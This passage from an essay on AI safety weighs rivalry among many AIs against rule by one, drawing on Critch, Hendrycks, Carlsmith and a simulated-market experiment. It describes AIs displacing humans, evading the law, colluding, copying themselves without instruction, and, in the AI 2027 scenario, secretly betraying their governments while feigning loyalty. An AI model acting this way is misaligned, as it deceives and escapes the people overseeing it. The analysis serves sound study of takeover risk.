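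Law among AIs could work well while companies own the agents and obey the courts. Among superhuman AIs that obeyed nobody, an institution could help anyone who applied to it only if enough powerful AIs were prepared to enforce its decisions.

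## The dangers of rivalry among AIs compared with the dangers of a single one

Rival AIs could stop every bid for dominance and still harm people through their rivalry. A single dominant AI would end the rivalry, but people would then depend on that AI or whoever controlled it. Choosing between these worlds means judging which danger is greater and whether people could reduce one without making the other worse.

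### People caught between warring AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, inconclusive wars between AIs. This could happen even if the AIs had no quarrel with people. For example, two AIs fighting over land could destroy crops that people need for food but the AIs do not.

Such a war could start by accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each system will retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. One malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so a false report has the same result.

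Human overseers help only if they have the time and authority to doubt the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors. He was right, but he had minutes to think, and people might not have that long if AIs fight in seconds. The threats that deter an AI from seeking dominance also make a false alarm more dangerous, and stronger threats can make the resulting accident worse.

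### Companies that crowd people out

Critch also tells a story in which people die out although nobody starts a war or intends any harm:

1. Several companies sell AI software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so almost every industry automates.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together they can build almost anything without outside help. Within a few years they replace most of their workers, who leave with generous payments.
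4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose track of what they are doing.
5. People enjoy the cheap goods, and nobody can show a court that the companies cause harm. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies keep expanding until farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out.

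The order of events hardly affects the outcome. Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and once more with banks that automate and governments that demand detailed reports. In the last version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. If a government shut down one company's AI, the other companies would take over its customers.

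A faster version ends with three automated organisations covering the Earth with factories. They divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting. The balance among them holds, as it did among the powers that partitioned Poland, but humans still die out.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that well-aligned AIs would not behave like this. An AI that served its company's shareholders would notice that they were running out of food, get them some, and explain the problem to the board while there was still time. Competition may force companies to produce and save as much as they can, but in Christiano's view it does not determine what they eventually do with the wealth.

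Critch replied that the boards themselves would loosen their control. In his account, regular meetings keep an AI's decisions close to what the board wants but slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but complies. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they never agree to do so, partly because of antitrust law.

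Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose one company spent nothing on them and grew by 30% a year. A rival that gave up a hundredth of that growth to look after people would be less than 5% smaller after twenty years, and could keep looking after them indefinitely. If the rival had to give up a fifth of that growth, the first company would be more than two and a half times the rival's size by then. Christiano thinks the cost is very small. Critch agrees that it is small in the long run, but thinks companies that ignore people could gain a large advantage early on, while everyone is racing.

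Christiano's objection is strong if alignment mostly succeeds. But many people hope for a balance among AIs because they expect some AIs to be misaligned, and these people can't count on well-aligned AIs to prevent the scenario Critch describes.

### AIs that spread by neglecting people

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a more general argument for expecting competition to produce AIs that neglect people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

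- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. AIs differ in their goals, abilities and limits.
- **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build new AIs from old ones or imitate those that sell well, and AIs may come to design their own successors.
- **Differences in spread.** Some variants multiply faster than others. Companies copy the AIs that make money and drop the rest.

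Selection among AIs doesn't require genes. If one AI has a rule never to break the law and another has a rule not to get caught breaking it, the second has more options and will sometimes earn more. Companies under pressure will tend to copy it. Hendrycks calls such an AI selfish, meaning that its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. If he is right, some developers could fully succeed in building AIs that care about people, and less caring AIs could still displace the ones they built.

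AIs that spend nothing on people can become the majority even if this lets them multiply only slightly faster than the rest. Suppose they start as 1% of all AIs and multiply 10% faster in each generation. They become the majority after about 48 generations and make up more than 99% after 100 generations. If their advantage is only 1%, they need about 460 generations to become the majority.

Hendrycks doubts that evolution would make AIs kind to people, although it has made some animals kind. Animals help their relatives, members of their own group, and others that may return the favour. AIs could help one another for similar reasons, but people are not related to AIs and would eventually have little to offer them. Selection might therefore produce AIs that cooperate well with each other but badly with people. That would weaken the protection premise. It would also weaken the resistance premise,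 because such AIs would find it easier to collude.

### An experiment with bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show how quickly a market can change AI agents. In each market, twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Bankrupt agents were removed, and an AI wrote prompts for their replacements by varying those of the most profitable agents. The agents had no information about how they earned money or the possibility of bankruptcy.

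In one market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. At first the agents wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent used up its starting balance of 1,000 units in the fifth round. By the end they wrote about 160, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In another market, where wrong answers cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94%.

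The pressure to write less made agents in the first market worse at arithmetic, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Models get more sums right when they write out their working. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so rewriting the prompts is unlikely to have caused the collapse.

The first market also lost variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same one of the original twenty. If this happens in real markets, competition could remove the differences that let one AI catch another's mistakes.

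The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. Customers who checked their sums would soon stop paying for wrong answers, so the experiment is a better guide to work that customers cannot easily check. A company's effect on people outside it is often hard for customers to check.

### Whether people are breeding AIs or letting them run wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. Dogs and cattle meet the conditions too, and people have bred them to be docile. Developers choose which AIs to build on, understand something of how they work, and can redesign them in large steps, none of which happens in the wild. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, which muddles the lines of descent that natural selection depends on. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks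 that AIs could become a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports that three scientists who study evolution and AI find the comparison with breeding too comforting. They argue that farmers choose cows for their milk, which doesn't affect whether people can control the cows, but developers choose AIs for intelligence, which might. They add that no single breeder is in charge once anyone can download and alter a model. Boudry answers that programs have become far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to control. He also thinks that many breeders with different tastes would produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs.

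A chess program has nothing to gain from escaping its owner, so it is weak evidence about agents that pursue goals in the world. The point about dogs is better, but it depends on the breeders wanting different things. Companies in the same market mostly want AIs that make money, and the first of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets ended with little variety.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even if people stay in control of it. Breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, so they may miss a failure that is rare and catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had trained to collaborate in some situations may be a milder example. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

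Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually go feral, and that attempts to wipe them out would favour the ones best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and the people who fight them, in which neither side wins permanently. He would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones, so his reassurance depends partly on a balance among AIs and on defence keeping up with attack.

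### Slowing selection or cancelling it

Selection acts over generations, so people can slow it down by controlling how often new AIs replace old ones. The selfish AIs in the earlier example would need 24 years to become a majority if each generation took six months because people trained and approved every AI, but seven weeks if AIs copied and altered themselves every day. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which AIs get computing power, and therefore which ones multiply. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes testing whether the system around a model lets it copy itself, vary and compete, so that regulators know when to step in.

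A law could also remove the selfish AIs' advantage. If every AI had to spend 5% of its income on people, those that wanted to spend nothing would grow no faster than the rest. The law would have to apply nearly everywhere, or companies could move to countries without it, as they do in Critch's story. It would also need a strong enforcer, which brings back the danger of a policing AI that dominates everyone.

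Developers can also design AIs to resist these pressures. Hendrycks discusses better training objectives, something like a conscience that can block harmful plans, and institutions in which cooperative AIs band together against selfish ones. He thinks each has serious gaps, so he would combine several so that one covers what another misses.

### Good values that drift

AIs can also lose good values without selection. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that AIs may keep learning, thinking things over and picking up opinions from one another. Even if this changed their values at random, nearly every change would lead away from human values, because there are far more ways to be indifferent to people than to care about them properly.

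Random changes to an AI's values add up slowly. If each change moves the values one unit in a random direction, they will typically be 10 units from where they started after 100 changes and 100 units after 10,000. People could probably correct this drift by comparing each AI with a saved copy of the original and retraining any that had moved too far. Correction would be harder if AIs shared parts of their minds directly, which Millidge compares to bacteria swapping genes, because a change in one AI could spread quickly to the others.

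Some change is welcome, since few people would want AIs to keep their makers' 2026 beliefs forever. A single dominant AI could also drift. It would have no rivals to push it in a worse direction, but also none to notice the change and object.

### What could go wrong with a single AI

If the first AI to become powerful enough takes over permanently, its developers have to get its goals right on the first attempt. Millidge thinks this is the greatest weakness of a world with one AI. He argues that researchers in 2015 could not have worked out how to align GPT-4 because they had never seen anything like it. Developers learned by training earlier models and correcting what went wrong. In a world of many AIs, a better successor might soon replace a bad AI, but a dominant AI with bad goals would prevent anyone from building that successor.

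Winner-takes-all contests also encourage haste. A developer that expects the first AI to rule everything has a strong reason to skip safety work that might let a rival finish first. It can be more careful if coming second would only mean losing some customers. But this advantage of a multipolar world is limited. Critch and Hendrycks both describe companies that cut corners just to stay in business.

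Most people could also end up worse off even if alignment succeeds. An AI that obeys one company or government gives that group power over everyone else. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, the people revolted or another country invaded. A group with a dominant AI could guard against all of these.

Cambodia shows why the last possibility matters. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people there between 1975 and 1979. No one inside the country could stop them, but Vietnam invaded and drove them from power. It acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese villages, so a rival state rescued Cambodians while defending its own interests. If one government had ruled the world, no other state could have intervened.

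A good dominant AI would have a lasting advantage over good AIs with rivals. It could spend as much as it liked on people without falling behind, and it could ban arms races and stop companies from polluting the air and water.

### Many gambles or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one because some of the many would probably be aligned. They admit that frequent wars among AIs could make a single AI the safer gamble for humanity, and that readers who think so can reverse their advice.

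The comparison depends on the period considered, because people face the risk of a bad dominant AI once but the risk of war among AIs every year. For illustration, suppose a single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and an aligned one would keep people safe for good. Suppose also that a world of many AIs has a 40% chance of containing enough that would protect people, but a 2% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. With many AIs, the chance that people are still safe would fall from 40% to about 15% after 50 years, and below the single AI's 10% after about 69. If the yearly risk of war were only 0.2%, the fall below 10% would take almost 700 years. A balance among AIs could therefore be safer than a single AI for a few decades but more dangerous in the long run, which is a reason to use those decades to find a safer arrangement.

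Joe Carlsmith asks whether having many AIs would help people if none of them shared those people's values. He starts from the worry that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would create a future with almost nothing in it that people care about. Many readers feel that this matters less when power is divided, but he has not found a strong explanation of why it should. He considers three:

- With more AIs, one of them is more likely to share a given person's values. This is true, but then those values do hold some power. It is also unlikely that any AI would have exactly the right ones.
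- Rivals might keep each AI from pursuing its goals to the extreme. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, since an AI that rivals hold back will still do the most it can within its limits.
- AIs that constantly have to deal with one another might create something healthier than any of them would alone, as living things do in an ecosystem. He thinks this is worth exploring, but sees no clear reason why people outside the process would like the result.

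The AIs might divide the universe and each do what it liked with its own part, with one making paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks. Anyone who cared about none of these would be no better off than if paperclips had filled everything. Carlsmith does not assume that AIs would do this, but someone who expects a better result needs to explain how it would happen.

Carlsmith disagrees with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein less than it seems. Their argument depends on some of the AIs being aligned, while he asks what happens if none is. His doubt is also partly about whether the future would be as good as it could be. People who mainly want to survive and run their own lives could accept AIs with only roughly the right values, which are more likely to exist than AIs with exactly the right ones. Having many AIs makes it more likely that some care about people at all, but nobody has shown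 that rivalry alone would make indifferent AIs protect people.

### Courses between rivalry and a single ruler

Several writers have proposed ways to avoid both unrestrained rivalry and a single ruler. They differ in which of the three premises they support.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology and to spread it widely. His examples include secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air. This mainly helps rival AIs persist, because those that can defend themselves quickly are harder to eliminate. It also gives people some protection that doesn't depend on any AI's goodwill, such as air filters that remove an engineered virus. But defensive technology wouldn't stop companies from buying up farmland, and richer AIs could afford better defences than most people could.

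In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. The threat should deter each state from trying. This supports persistence and resistance, and it relies on governments rather than AIs to resist. It works only while people control the governments and their weapons. Governments would also have to judge from outside when a project had become dangerous. Satellite photographs can show them a data centre but can't reveal a better training method, so they might strike too late or attack a harmless project. That could start the kind of accidental war that Critch describes.

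The controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would help agents keep a misaligned one in check by making collusion harder, and would help protect humans by having people check what leaves the market. It could also address Hendrycks's argument about selection, because its operators could charge every agent for harm to outsiders, so that neglecting people would no longer be an advantage. These safeguards work only if the agents stay in the market. A company that ran its agents elsewhere would avoid the charges and delays, and its agents would tend to spread, so governments would have to be able to stop companies from leaving.

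The fictional forecast *AI 2027* describes a treaty between the United States and China that an AI enforces. The two countries' AIs negotiate the terms and design the enforcer together. In principle, the enforcer could support all three premises by preserving the balance, stopping anyone who broke the treaty, and protecting people as the treaty required. But it would also be strong enough to overrule both countries, so the treaty would replace a balance of power with a single ruler that two parties built.

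Neither of the forecast's endings makes this look safe. In one, the Chinese AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its government in return for resources in distant space. In the other, both AIs are misaligned. They present the enforcer as loyal to all humanity, but it serves their goals and eventually kills nearly everyone. Defensive technology and the threat of sabotage can do some good before anyone knows how to align a superhuman AI, but a treaty like this one can't, because the people who sign it have to know what the enforcer will do once nobody can overrule it.
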